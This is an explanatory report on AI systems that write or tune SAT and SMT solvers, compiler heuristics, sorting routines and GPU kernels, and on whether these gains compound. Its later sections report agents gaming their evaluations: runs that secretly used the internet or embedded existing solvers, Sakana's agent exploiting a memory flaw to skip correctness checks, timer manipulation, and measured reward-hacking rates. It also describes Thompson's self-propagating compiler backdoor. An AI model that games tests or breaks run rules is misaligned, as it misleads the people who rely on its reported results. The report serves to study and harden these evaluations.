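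The improvements are also specific to the kind of problem that guided the search. The solvers did well on new problems of that kind but had difficulty with others, much as Vampire's neural networks did when moved between libraries. SATLUTION's solvers had to do well on a mixture of 400 competition formulas, which may be why their gains carried over to the next year's mixture.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the code for LLM2SMT, an SMT solver, rather than modifying an existing solver. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, extends SAT with facts about things like numbers and functions. For example, an SMT solver can detect that x = y contradicts f(x) ≠ f(y), whereas a SAT solver would treat these as two unrelated variables. Claude started from a short prompt that pointed to a published algorithm for reasoning about equalities, and people inspected the code only minimally.

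LLM2SMT shows that a model can turn published methods into a solver, but not that it can improve a strong one. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a later project that did both. Its AI-written SMT solver for linear arithmetic, with automatically tuned settings, solved more problems than OpenSMT, the winner of its category at the 2026 SMT competition. The agent usually began with a naive version of each algorithm and needed considerable human supervision to make it efficient.

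### AI-written solvers in the 2026 competition

By 2026 the SAT Competition had separate categories for solvers that AI had written or tuned. Under that year's rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers must meet the same conditions as the others but cannot win the regular prizes. Each track has a separate award for the best of them.

Green and colleagues report that a solver they built from more than a hundred AI-written programs won "the SAT track" in 2026. They presumably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas, since both they and SAtRes name a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner of the main track. That solver combines Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool and solved 276 formulas.

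The AI-written programs came from a prototype of a method that Green and colleagues call hyperspecialization. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, instead of improving one general solver. They gave the agent 80 per cent of the formulas in each family for training and kept the rest for testing. The agent had two hours of working time and could test its solver on the training formulas up to ten times.

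The resulting programs often avoid the usual search. One recognises formulas that require more rooks than a chessboard has room for, and proves them unsatisfiable by counting. About 61 per cent of the specialist solvers construct answers or proofs directly from such structure, although 57.5 per cent also include CDCL. Green and colleagues found no new algorithms among them, because the agents had matched known methods to each family of formulas.

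On the held-out formulas, the specialists reduced PAR-2 by a factor of 12 on average. The baseline for each family was whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on its training formulas. Including the time to check the answers lowered the factor to 5. In one family, it turned a 917-fold improvement into a result more than three times worse than the baseline, because the solver quickly wrote proofs that took very long to check. The specialists beat the baseline on 121 of the 189 families, with or without checking time. Each specialist took about an hour and a half to produce and cost about $37.

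An audit of 567 runs found seven in which the agent had broken the rules by using the internet or including an existing solver in its program. Green and colleagues discarded and repeated those runs. A proof checker would not have detected this kind of cheating, because the answers could still be correct.

Each run also starts from scratch, so a good solver for one family does not make the next easier to write. Most of the specialized solvers quickly return "unknown" on formulas outside their own family.

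The gains were less reliable when Green and colleagues put specialists into five real systems and gave them new tasks. In two systems that check whether circuits are equivalent, the specialists were faster than the existing tools, even counting the time needed to check their answers. In one of these, though, they could handle only half of the new circuits. In two systems for verifying software, they were slower than the existing tools. In the fifth system, the package manager Conda, the specialist was somewhat faster than the older SAT solver when its answers weren't checked, but it took nearly 20 times as long as Conda's newer tool, which works on the packages directly instead of translating the whole problem into SAT.

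## Compilers with learned or discovered heuristics

A SAT solver can output a proof with each answer, but ordinary compilers do not prove that their machine code matches the behavior specified by the source code. The safety of an AI-made change to a compiler therefore depends largely on which part it affects. A rule that only chooses among legal transformations poses little risk to correctness, while a new transformation or new machine code needs its own check.

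### Function inlining

Much of this work uses LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler components that includes clang, a compiler for C and C++. LLVM translates source code into an intermediate representation (IR), a simpler language that is largely independent of the processor. A series of programs called passes then rewrites the IR to make it smaller or faster, and the last stages turn it into machine code.

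Function inlining, an important compiler pass, replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. Suppose a function adds tax to a price unless the customer is exempt, and one call always marks the customer as exempt. After inlining that call, the compiler can delete the tax calculation from the copy. Inlining also removes the small overhead of the call itself. But many copies of a long function make a program larger, and can slow it down because less of it fits in the processor's fast instruction cache.

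Each inlining choice affects later ones, because inlining a call makes the surrounding function longer. Finding the best set of choices for a whole program is NP-hard, so LLVM relies on a hand-written heuristic. It estimates how much code the inlined function's body would leave after simplification and compares that estimate with a threshold that depends on factors such as how often the call runs.

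### MLGO's neural network

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced this heuristic with a small neural network. It optimized for program size, which matters on phones, rather than speed, partly because timings are noisy.

The network learned by trial and error from the size of the compiled code, because nobody knows which calls are best to inline. For each call it received 11 numbers, including how many callers the function had and how many instructions inlining would probably remove. It trained on a Google search application with more than 28,000 modules. After about 150 hours of training, the best network made this application 5.94 per cent smaller than LLVM's strongest size setting did. A faster training method reached 4.95 per cent in about 12 hours.

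The networks also achieved savings of up to 7 per cent on software they had not trained on. Four months later, after developers had changed both LLVM and the test programs, the savings had shrunk somewhat but were still substantial. This mattered because Google did not want to retrain the network for every release.

Trofin and colleagues summarise their approach to correctness as "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". The network's only output is whether to inline a call, and other code checks that inlining is legal and carries it out. A bad network could still make a program enormous, so LLVM limits how much the code can grow. The network does not learn while the compiler is in use, so the same source code always produces the same output.

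The 2021 paper reports no speed gains, only plans to work on speed, including through register allocation, which decides which values stay in the processor's few fastest storage slots. LLVM can now use learned policies for register allocation too.

### Magellan: heuristics in readable code

Compiler engineers can't easily read or repair a neural network, and each new use requires more machine-learning code inside the compiler. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, had a language model write the heuristic in ordinary C++ instead. Their system uses AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for evolving programs, and its full version repeats four steps:

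1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an inlining rule but leaves the numerical thresholds as adjustable settings.
2. The system rebuilds LLVM with the new rule, compiles a large program and measures the result.
3. A conventional tuning program tries different values for the settings.
4. AlphaEvolve receives the best score and the logs, and picks promising rules for the model to vary.

The search started with a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, even without the tuning step, the model had written a rule that made a Google search application 5.23 per cent smaller than LLVM's hand-written heuristic did. When the model could only combine 38 ready-made measurements, the reduction stopped at 4.27 per cent. With the tuning step, the search passed 5 per cent in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65 per cent to 13 per cent.

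The new rule has 143 lines of code, against 2,115 for LLVM's, although LLVM's heuristic also has to handle programs that need speed. One of the new rule's main ideas is to inline functions called from only one place, because the compiler can then remove both the call and the original function. LLVM's heuristic inlines less when the goal is to save space.

Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the rule saved 8.79 per cent on average, compared with 8.52 per cent for MLGO's network. This shows that a short, readable rule can match a neural network. The difference is too small to show that written rules are better, especially since the network was about two years old.

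Improving speed was much harder. The test program was clang itself, already optimised using records of which parts run most often. After 60 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule made clang 2.4 per cent slower than LLVM's heuristic did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, failed to beat LLVM's heuristic in 100 rounds, which took about a week. It beat the heuristic only when Chen and colleagues started it from the older model's best rule, and the final gain was 0.61 per cent.

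The first search therefore made the second more productive by giving it a better starting point. The improver itself got better only because Google had released a new model. The 0.61 per cent gain was measured on the same benchmark that guided the search. Because each round tested 40 combinations of settings, some of the gain could be due to chance, and the paper reports no speed tests on other programs.

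For register allocation, the search ended with a rule that gives every value the same priority. On a large search workload, this rule performed within 0.15 per cent of LLVM's elaborate hand-written priorities, which suggests that those priorities contribute little there.

Magellan also checks that inlining is legal before it runs the new rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that the compiler's output is correct whatever the rule decides, which assumes that the existing passes are correct and that the new code only reads the program. A neural network that returns one number cannot alter the program, but the C++ rule has direct access to the call and could in principle change it, so an engineer should read the rule's 143 lines before using them.

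Other researchers use language models instead of a compiler to translate or optimise code directly. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) reports that projects the size of LLVM or the Linux kernel are far too large for these methods. Having a model write a heuristic avoids this problem, because the compiler can apply the heuristic to programs of any size.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, wrote new machine code instead of choosing among existing transformations. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues used it to write routines that sort three, four or five items. Larger sorting programs break a list into short pieces and call routines like these many times.

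AlphaDev builds a sorting routine one processor instruction at a time, treating each instruction as a move in a game. It is rewarded for sorting test inputs correctly and for short or fast code. A neural network learns from these games and guides the search. For three items, AlphaDev found a routine with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and a brute-force search that took more than three days proved that no shorter one exists. For four items it matched the human record of 28 instructions, and for five it cut the record from 46 to 42.

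One saving comes from the last part of the three-item routine, which receives values A, B and C and returns them in order. The human version computes the first output as the smallest of all three, while AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B. This is safe because an earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C.

For example, if A, B and C are 2, 1 and 3, the shortened code correctly returns 1, 2, 3. If they were 2, 3 and 1, which the earlier step rules out, it would return 2, 3, 2 and lose the 1. Copying the shortcut into a program without the earlier step would introduce a serious bug.

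AlphaDev's routines only copy and compare values, so their behaviour depends only on the relative order of the inputs. Three items have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five items have 541. Testing a routine successfully on all of them therefore proves that it is correct for every input.

The number of orders grows quickly, to 545,835 for eight items. Traditional sorting networks, which only compare and swap pairs of values, do not need to be tested on all of them, because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything. Mankowitz and colleagues found that this well-known shortcut does not hold for machine code in general. One 26-instruction program sorts every four-item sequence of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They therefore restricted the instructions AlphaDev could use in larger routines and proved that the shortcut works under those restrictions.

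The team used a weaker check for another task, decoding numbers in a Google data format. AlphaDev's routine was about three times as fast as the human one, but the correctness test used only 80 inputs that cover common cases, so a routine could pass it and still fail on a rare input.

Engineers translated the sorting routines into C++ and added them to LLVM's standard library. The next table shows the change in running time on three processors, where a negative number means the new version is faster.

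| Items sorted | Intel Skylake, integers | ARMv8, integers | AMD Zen 2, integers | Intel Skylake, decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55.2% | −51.0% | −60.2% | −60.7% |
| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | no clear change | +1.2% |

The gain shrinks quickly on longer lists because most of the sorting time goes to work outside the short routines. For decimal numbers on the Intel processor, the new version was slightly slower on most of the longer lists. AlphaDev's discoveries account for only part of the large gains on short lists. The new routines also avoid the branches in LLVM's old ones, where the processor must guess which instruction comes next.

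A reply, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), tested a straightforward C++ routine that also sorts three items without branches. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine, but AlphaDev's took about 6 per cent longer to run. Instruction count is therefore an imperfect guide to speed, even for such short programs.

The benefit also depends on the sorting program that uses the routines. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) added the routines to quick sort, a common method for sorting longer lists. On random lists of 10,000 items, the best combination was about 1.25 times as fast as before, but the advantage shrank for longer lists. On already sorted lists, one combination stayed about 1.5 times as fast up to a million items.

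### Checking translations with Alive2

Compiler developers add rewrite rules, which replace one pattern of instructions with a more efficient one, but they can rarely test a rule on every possible case. Language models are starting to write these rules too. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) evaluates agents that add them to LLVM, and it cites LPO, a system that uses language models to discover missing ones.

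Rewrite rules can be wrong in subtle ways. Suppose a rule replaces (x × 2) ÷ 2 with x. With 8-bit unsigned numbers, which start again from 0 after 255, doubling 200 gives 144, and halving that gives 72. The rule would change the answer from 72 to 200. For signed numbers, C does not define what happens when a result is too large, so the compiler may assume this never happens, which makes the same rule legal.

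*Alive2*, by Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), presents a tool that checks such changes through translation validation. The tool takes a function's IR before and after optimisation and uses an SMT solver to look for an input on which the new version does something the old one did not allow. If the solver proves there is none, the change is safe for that function. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that the two versions need not be equivalent, because compilers may change a program's meaning in permitted ways. The signed version of the rule above is one such change.

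The team ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs. They also contributed eight corrections to the document that defines what LLVM's IR means. Both MLGO and Magellan rely on existing passes to preserve a program's meaning, but the bugs show that passes do not always do so. A new heuristic can also expose old bugs by combining passes in ways that people rarely tested.

Alive2 has several limits:

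- **Loops.** It examines only a fixed number of repetitions. If it stops after four, it can miss a bug that first appears in the tenth.
- **Changes across functions.** According to *Alive2 Part 2*, an early account of the tool, it did not support passes that optimise across function boundaries. Inlining is one of these, so Alive2 could not check the transformation that MLGO and Magellan control.
- **Other parts of the compiler.** It did not cover all of LLVM's IR. It also does not check the final translation into machine code, though researchers have since extended it to do this for ARM processors.

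Like a checked SAT proof, a successful check covers only the case examined, so the same pass could still make a mistake on the next function.

### Compilers that compile themselves

Compilers were optimising themselves long before language models existed. Many are written in the language they translate, so they can compile their own source code. A compiler that produces faster programs can then produce a faster version of itself. The standard way of building GCC, a widely used family of compilers, shows why repeating this step does not keep making the compiler faster.

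Let S be GCC's source code, and let C(S) be the program that a compiler C produces from S. If C₀ is the compiler already on the machine, the build has three stages:

1. C₁ = C₀(S). This program follows GCC's rules, but it may be slow if C₀ is poor at optimisation.
2. C₂ = C₁(S). This version benefits from GCC's own optimisations, so it may run faster than C₁.
3. C₃ = C₂(S). This version should be identical to C₂.

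C₁ and C₂ may run at different speeds, but both follow the instructions in S, so they should produce the same output from the same input. When the input is S itself, this means that C₁(S) = C₂(S), or C₂ = C₃. The process has then reached a fixed point, and further rounds would only reproduce the same file.

GCC's build compiles the compiler in stages and tests it by comparing the results of the second and third. The compiler "should produce the same object files regardless of how it itself was compiled", according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*. GCC's build guide warns that a difference probably means the second-stage compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly.

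GCC can also record which of its own instructions run most often and use the record to rebuild itself. In experiments with an old version, this made it about 7 per cent faster at compiling C programs. Repeating the process would add little, because the new record would be almost the same as the old one.

Getting beyond the fixed point requires a change to S, such as the one Magellan makes when it writes a new inlining rule. The first build contains the rule, the second also benefits from it, and the process then stops again. A faster clang could shorten Magellan's next search, which spends much of its time compiling. This is compounding in principle, but it is far too weak to sustain itself. Even if the search spent all its time running clang, a gain of 0.61 per cent would save only about an hour in a week.

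### A flaw that survives recompilation

The fixed-point argument assumes that C₀ translates S faithfully. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), showed what can happen if it does not.

Thompson began with a harmless example. C programmers write "\v" for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. To make the compiler recognize "\v", he put the number 11 in its source code and compiled it. He could then replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler already translated "\v" to 11. The number no longer appeared in the source, but each compiler built it into the next.

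Thompson used the same method to hide an attack:

1. He changed the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.
2. He added a second change that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this version, installed it and removed both changes from the source.

The source code was now clean, but every compiler built with the installed one still contained the attack. GCC's comparison would not catch this, because the second and third stages would both contain the hidden code and so would match. The same source can therefore have two fixed points, one clean and one corrupted, and the starting compiler determines which one the build reaches.

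Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force report that he could no longer identify. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) traces it to a 1974 security study of the Multics operating system by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

Wheeler also develops a defence, an early version of which Henry Spencer had briefly suggested online. Suppose that C is a suspect compiler said to have compiled itself from source code S, and that T is an unrelated compiler. T first compiles S. The result, T(S), will usually differ from C because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as S specifies. T(S) then compiles S again. By the fixed-point argument, the final program should match C bit for bit. If C contains Thompson's attack and T does not, the two files will differ.

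T can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it compiles S correctly and does not contain the same attack. Compilation must also be repeatable, since a timestamp in the output could make two files differ even without an attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under its stated assumptions, with help from the automatic theorem prover Prover9. He then demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

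A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If an improver wrote a harmful rule openly into S, both files would contain it and still match, so someone still has to review the source. Engineers can review Magellan's 143 lines, but nobody can check MLGO's network line by line because it is a block of numbers. The network can do less damage, though, because it only decides whether to inline a call.

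## GPU kernels that speed up the training of AI models

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar AI chip. Training a language model means running a limited set of kernels an enormous number of times. If a language model writes a faster kernel and its developer uses that kernel to train the next model, it has helped to produce its own successor. SATLUTION's faster solvers did not help to produce a new Claude model in this way.

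In February 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) predicted a compounding process in which smarter AI systems design better GPU kernels, which make the next systems cheaper to train. Google DeepMind reported a working example three months later.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The example came from AlphaEvolve, the agent that Magellan later used to write compiler heuristics. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its general design. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

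1. It takes a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the engineer has provided.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, usually as passages of old code with their replacements.
4. The evaluation function tests the edited program, often on easy cases first so that bad ideas fail cheaply.
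5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the high-scoring ones, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that helps later. In 2025 AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Gemini also wrote extra instructions for the prompts, and these instructions evolved in a separate database. AlphaEvolve can therefore change a small part of its own improvement process during a run.

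Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components by removing them one at a time from a search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Results got worse when AlphaEvolve always started from the same program, when it could not evolve its prompts, and when it used only a small model. The last result matters most for self-improvement because it suggests that improving Gemini would also improve AlphaEvolve.

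### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

The kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It runs on Google's AI chips, TPUs, and divides each matrix into rectangular tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. When it multiplies two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns using square tiles of 64 rows and columns, the chip fetches each input number 16 times. Tiles of 128 reduce that to 8 times but take up four times as much memory. The best tile dimensions depend on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip, so engineers either write a heuristic by hand or search again for every new shape.

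AlphaEvolve wrote a new heuristic for choosing the tiles. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, used half of them to guide the search and kept the rest for a held-out test. They report four uses of AlphaEvolve in Google's computing systems:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result | What protects correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Tile sizes in a Gemini training kernel | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | The heuristic leaves the mathematical operation alone |
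| Choice of machines for jobs in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | The heuristic ranks only machines that can run the job |
| Attention code for running a model on GPUs | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster | Tests on random inputs, then expert review |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Unnecessary bits removed | Verification by chip designers |

The scheduling heuristic scores each machine as −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that a job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms lower the score as c and m diverge. Suppose a job would use half the free processor capacity on each of two machines, but half the free memory on the first and a tenth on the second. The first machine scores −3 and the second −5.8, so the scheduler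 picks the first, although the second has more free memory. Putting the job on the second would leave that machine short of processor capacity, with memory that few other jobs could use.

The improvement in the TPU circuit was less important than it sounds, because Google's other design tools found the same simplification independently. The attention result applies to running a finished model, so it doesn't shorten training.

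AlphaEvolve also saved engineering time. Novikov and colleagues say it found the tiling heuristic in days, while engineers would have needed several months of dedicated work. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), however, estimates the human effort at weeks.

### Why the training gain has a low ceiling

A 23 per cent faster kernel reduced training time by only 1 per cent because the chips spend most of their time on other work. Let f be the share of the old training time that the kernel took. If the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast and nothing else changes, then

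(1 − f) + f/1.23 = 0.99

and f is about 0.053. The kernel took roughly 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only 5 per cent. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Google presumably rounded the 1 per cent, which means the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent.

Each further speedup of the same kernel saves less training time. After the first, the kernel takes about 4.4 per cent of the shortened training time. Speeding it up by another factor of 1.23 would save 0.8 per cent, and a third speedup of the same size would save 0.7 per cent.

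The savings would be larger if AlphaEvolve could improve many kernels. Speeding up every part of training by a factor of 1.23 would reduce the total time by about 19 per cent. But the faster code makes AlphaEvolve better only if Google uses the savings to train a better model. A 1 per cent saving on a 100-day training run frees one day, and using that day for more training would probably make little difference to Gemini's ability to write kernels. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each cycle of the feedback loop takes months. They also raise the possibility of training future Gemini models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves with many attempts, which could help the next AlphaEvolve more directly.

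### What Google DeepMind said in 2026

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a core part of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Engineers regularly used it to help design the next generation of TPUs. It also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small store of frequently used data), a task that had previously taken people months. The company gave no new figure for the time saved in training Gemini.

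That month Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the current stage was "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In November his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made the stronger claim that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

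Kavukcuoglu also said on Google DeepMind's podcast that AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that he considers a complete self-improvement loop without people still far off. Google has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control or how much of Gemini's progress comes from automated research. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the effect is much larger than the 1 per cent of 2025 or grows from one model to the next.

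### CompoundingKernel

In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a larger search in more detail. Their system, built at Amazon, writes whole kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip instead of choosing tile sizes for an existing kernel. They tested it on SOL-ExecBench, a public NVIDIA benchmark with 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. For each problem, the system starts with a definition in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, without a finished kernel.

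Claude Opus 5.5 serves as both the controller and the "child" agents. The controller reads an archive of every correct kernel found so far for a given problem, chooses one to build on or asks for a new design, and writes a direction to try. A child agent then writes a new kernel following that direction. Programs outside the model test and time the kernel, and add it to the archive if it passes. More than a thousand agents worked at once.

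On the 209 problems that Qu and colleagues entered in the public rankings, the final kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's reference code (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very large ratios). The median was 3.78, and two kernels were slower than the reference. As of 11 November 2026, CompoundingKernel ranked first in all three collections it entered, but it held first place on only 89 of the 209 individual problems.

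The archive is useful partly because it keeps slow kernels. On one problem, a kernel ran 9.71 times as fast as the reference, but a new version with a rewritten attention step ran only 1.52 times as fast. The next version fixed a memory problem and reached 7.10. A third put the new attention step into the best kernel of the time and reached 13.97, a new record, and its descendants eventually reached 27.36. A loop that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded this design. The team measured these speeds on its own machines, which run faster than the benchmark's.

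### More attempts or better choices?

Qu and colleagues compared the Claude controller with a coded search policy that used a fixed formula to pick the next kernel to build on. The formula is

speed ÷ best speed + 0.7 × √(ln(N + 1) ÷ (children + 1))

where N is the number of kernels in the archive and "children" is the number already built on the kernel in question. The first part favours fast kernels and the second favours neglected ones. With 100 kernels in the archive, the fastest one scores about 1.5 if it already has eight children. A kernel only 60 per cent as fast but with no children scores 2.1, so the policy tries it first.

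The Claude controller and the coded policy each had 24 hours per problem. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When Qu and colleagues counted only as many of its attempts as the coded policy had made, the controller did better on 15 problems and worse on 23, so its choices were no better per attempt.

The coded policy was slower partly because it waited for a whole batch of children to finish before starting the next batch, while the controller replaced each child as soon as it finished. A coded policy that also replaced children individually might have closed much of the gap. The comparison also used an earlier version of the system, with one run per method on each problem.

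The team found a similar bottleneck in the main run. Each agent reserved a GPU while it compiled its code, so every GPU had a queue even though it was busy only about 13 per cent of the time. After an update that moved compilation outside the reserved period and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits how far the search can scale. This is plausible, since more agents would only have lengthened the queues, but the team has not tested it by varying the number of agents.

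### Does CompoundingKernel compound?

Each kernel in the archive can give later attempts a better starting point, as earlier rules did in Magellan. Gains can accumulate this way, but the run's results show no sign of acceleration. The first 2 per cent of attempts produced 81 per cent of the total gain in benchmark score. The score approaches a maximum as a kernel nears the hardware's limit, so gains would slow to some extent even if the improver were getting better.

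Agents also cannot use the archives to carry lessons from one problem to another, because each agent sees only the archive for its own problem and run. Claude itself stayed the same throughout.

The update that raised the evaluation rate is the best candidate for a change that made the system better at finding improvements. Agents monitored the system and fixed faults in the software around the search, and people approved the changes. The faster system could then test more kernels per hour. But Qu and colleagues measured the rate before and after the update in a live run, rather than running the old and new versions from the same starting point. They also do not show that the faster system found its next upgrade any sooner, which compounding would require.

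They also do not report running Claude on the new kernels. They plan to try the kernels in software that serves AI models, but expect a smaller gain than on the benchmark because such software already uses well-tuned kernels. For the same reason, a lab could not expect its training to become 4.40 times as fast.

### Kernels that pass their tests

AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic, like MLGO's inlining network, only chooses among valid options, but a system that writes the whole kernel can write an incorrect one. CompoundingKernel's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, so people can't check them as fast as the agents write them. Qu and colleagues considered formal verification, but the tools they found could not model important features of the B200, and the best tool would have covered only about 16 per cent of the problems.

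They therefore compare each kernel's output with the reference on sample inputs. This comparison is inexact because computers round decimal numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, so the test has to allow a small error. A kernel can stay within that limit on the test inputs and exceed it on others.

One kernel used low-precision arithmetic to save time. It was 5.73 times as fast as the reference and passed every official test, but its rounding errors grew with the number of terms being summed, and it failed on some larger inputs. Fixing the problem reduced the speedup to 4.17 times. The search continued from the corrected kernel and later reached 15.20 times, so requiring accuracy did not prevent a much larger speedup.

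The team's own scorer was also faulty, and for a while it accepted kernels that had completed only some of the tests. After finding the mistake, the researchers removed the affected results, which lowered some of the best recorded scores.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

A more public failure occurred in February 2025, when Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This agent translated PyTorch operations into kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, and improved them with an evolutionary algorithm. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch.

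Outside readers tested the kernels and could not reproduce the gains. Sakana thanked them, in an update reprinted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), for discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) added the company's admission within days of the launch.

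The agent cheated without being instructed to, because the loop kept whatever scored well and a kernel that skips the work can look extremely fast. Eurisko's heuristic H59 had reached the top ranking in much the same way.

Sakana has since replaced its original claims with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. Language models help screen out incorrect kernels. The new paper still reports kernels that beat PyTorch in practical applications, but its summary no longer claims speedups of 10 to 100 times.

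### How often higher scores mislead

The 2026 study *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured the problem across thousands of runs, with three leading models and five agent designs. The agents could see their scores on a public set of tests while they improved their code. The researchers then evaluated the same code on a hidden set that the agents could not use, and counted a run as reward hacking if the public score rose but the hidden score did not.

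By this measure, 73.8 per cent of the runs on KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels, were reward hacking. The rate on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithmic problems, was 46.8 per cent. The rate rose with longer runs, from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8 per cent after 100.

These figures include cases where an agent honestly tuned a kernel to the public inputs but the tuning did not help elsewhere, so they do not measure how often agents deliberately cheated. Some of the increase over time may be due to luck, because longer runs include more attempts. Whatever the cause, a rising public score was weak evidence of a better kernel.

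The study also had agents review their own work, either at random points or after a suspicious jump in the score. This reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it increased reward hacking.

### Which changes to the evaluation helped

Tests on inputs that did not guide the search have been more reliable. Qu and colleagues cite a stricter re-evaluation of KernelBench results in which the best model's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. In their own system, tests with extra input sizes and extreme values caught the kernel with growing rounding errors.

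Evaluators also need to check that a kernel does the work it is credited with. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common failures, such as handing the calculation to an existing library or writing a new kernel that the program never uses. The lab revised its tasks and tests in response, but automatic tests may still miss such cases. In CompoundingKernel, one kernel that fell back on a library passed every automatic check but failed code review. Its replacement ran at less than a third of the reference speed.

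Public competitions are harder to protect because entrants can study the evaluation code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found exploits that manipulated the timer or produced measured speeds that no hardware could reach. They built another layer of checks for live competitions, where both people and agents submit kernels.

Thorough checking uses the same GPUs as the search. When CompoundingKernel's agents ran the extra accuracy tests themselves, the tests took an estimated quarter of the reserved GPU time. The team switched to checking new records automatically and giving every kernel a full check before submitting it to the benchmark. Only 2.6 per cent of all candidates then received the extra tests during the search, but those candidates included 94.9 per cent of the new records. Most kernels in the archive, including some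 that later attempts built on, had passed only the ordinary tests.

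## Neural architecture search and learned optimisers

A faster GPU kernel speeds up training but leaves the resulting model much the same. The choice of architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training), however, affects the model itself. Programs can now search for both. The improver is often a neural network too, so a better architecture or optimiser could help to build a better improver. In a 2021 experiment, learned optimisers improved by training one another.

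### How architecture search works

An architecture search has three parts. The search space defines which networks the program may build. The search strategy is the heuristic that picks the next network to try. The third part estimates how good each network is, usually by training it and measuring its accuracy on validation data, which is kept out of training.

Evaluating candidate networks takes the most compute in neural architecture search. If a network has 12 layers and each layer can be one of five types, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible networks. Training each for an hour would take a single GPU about 28,000 years.

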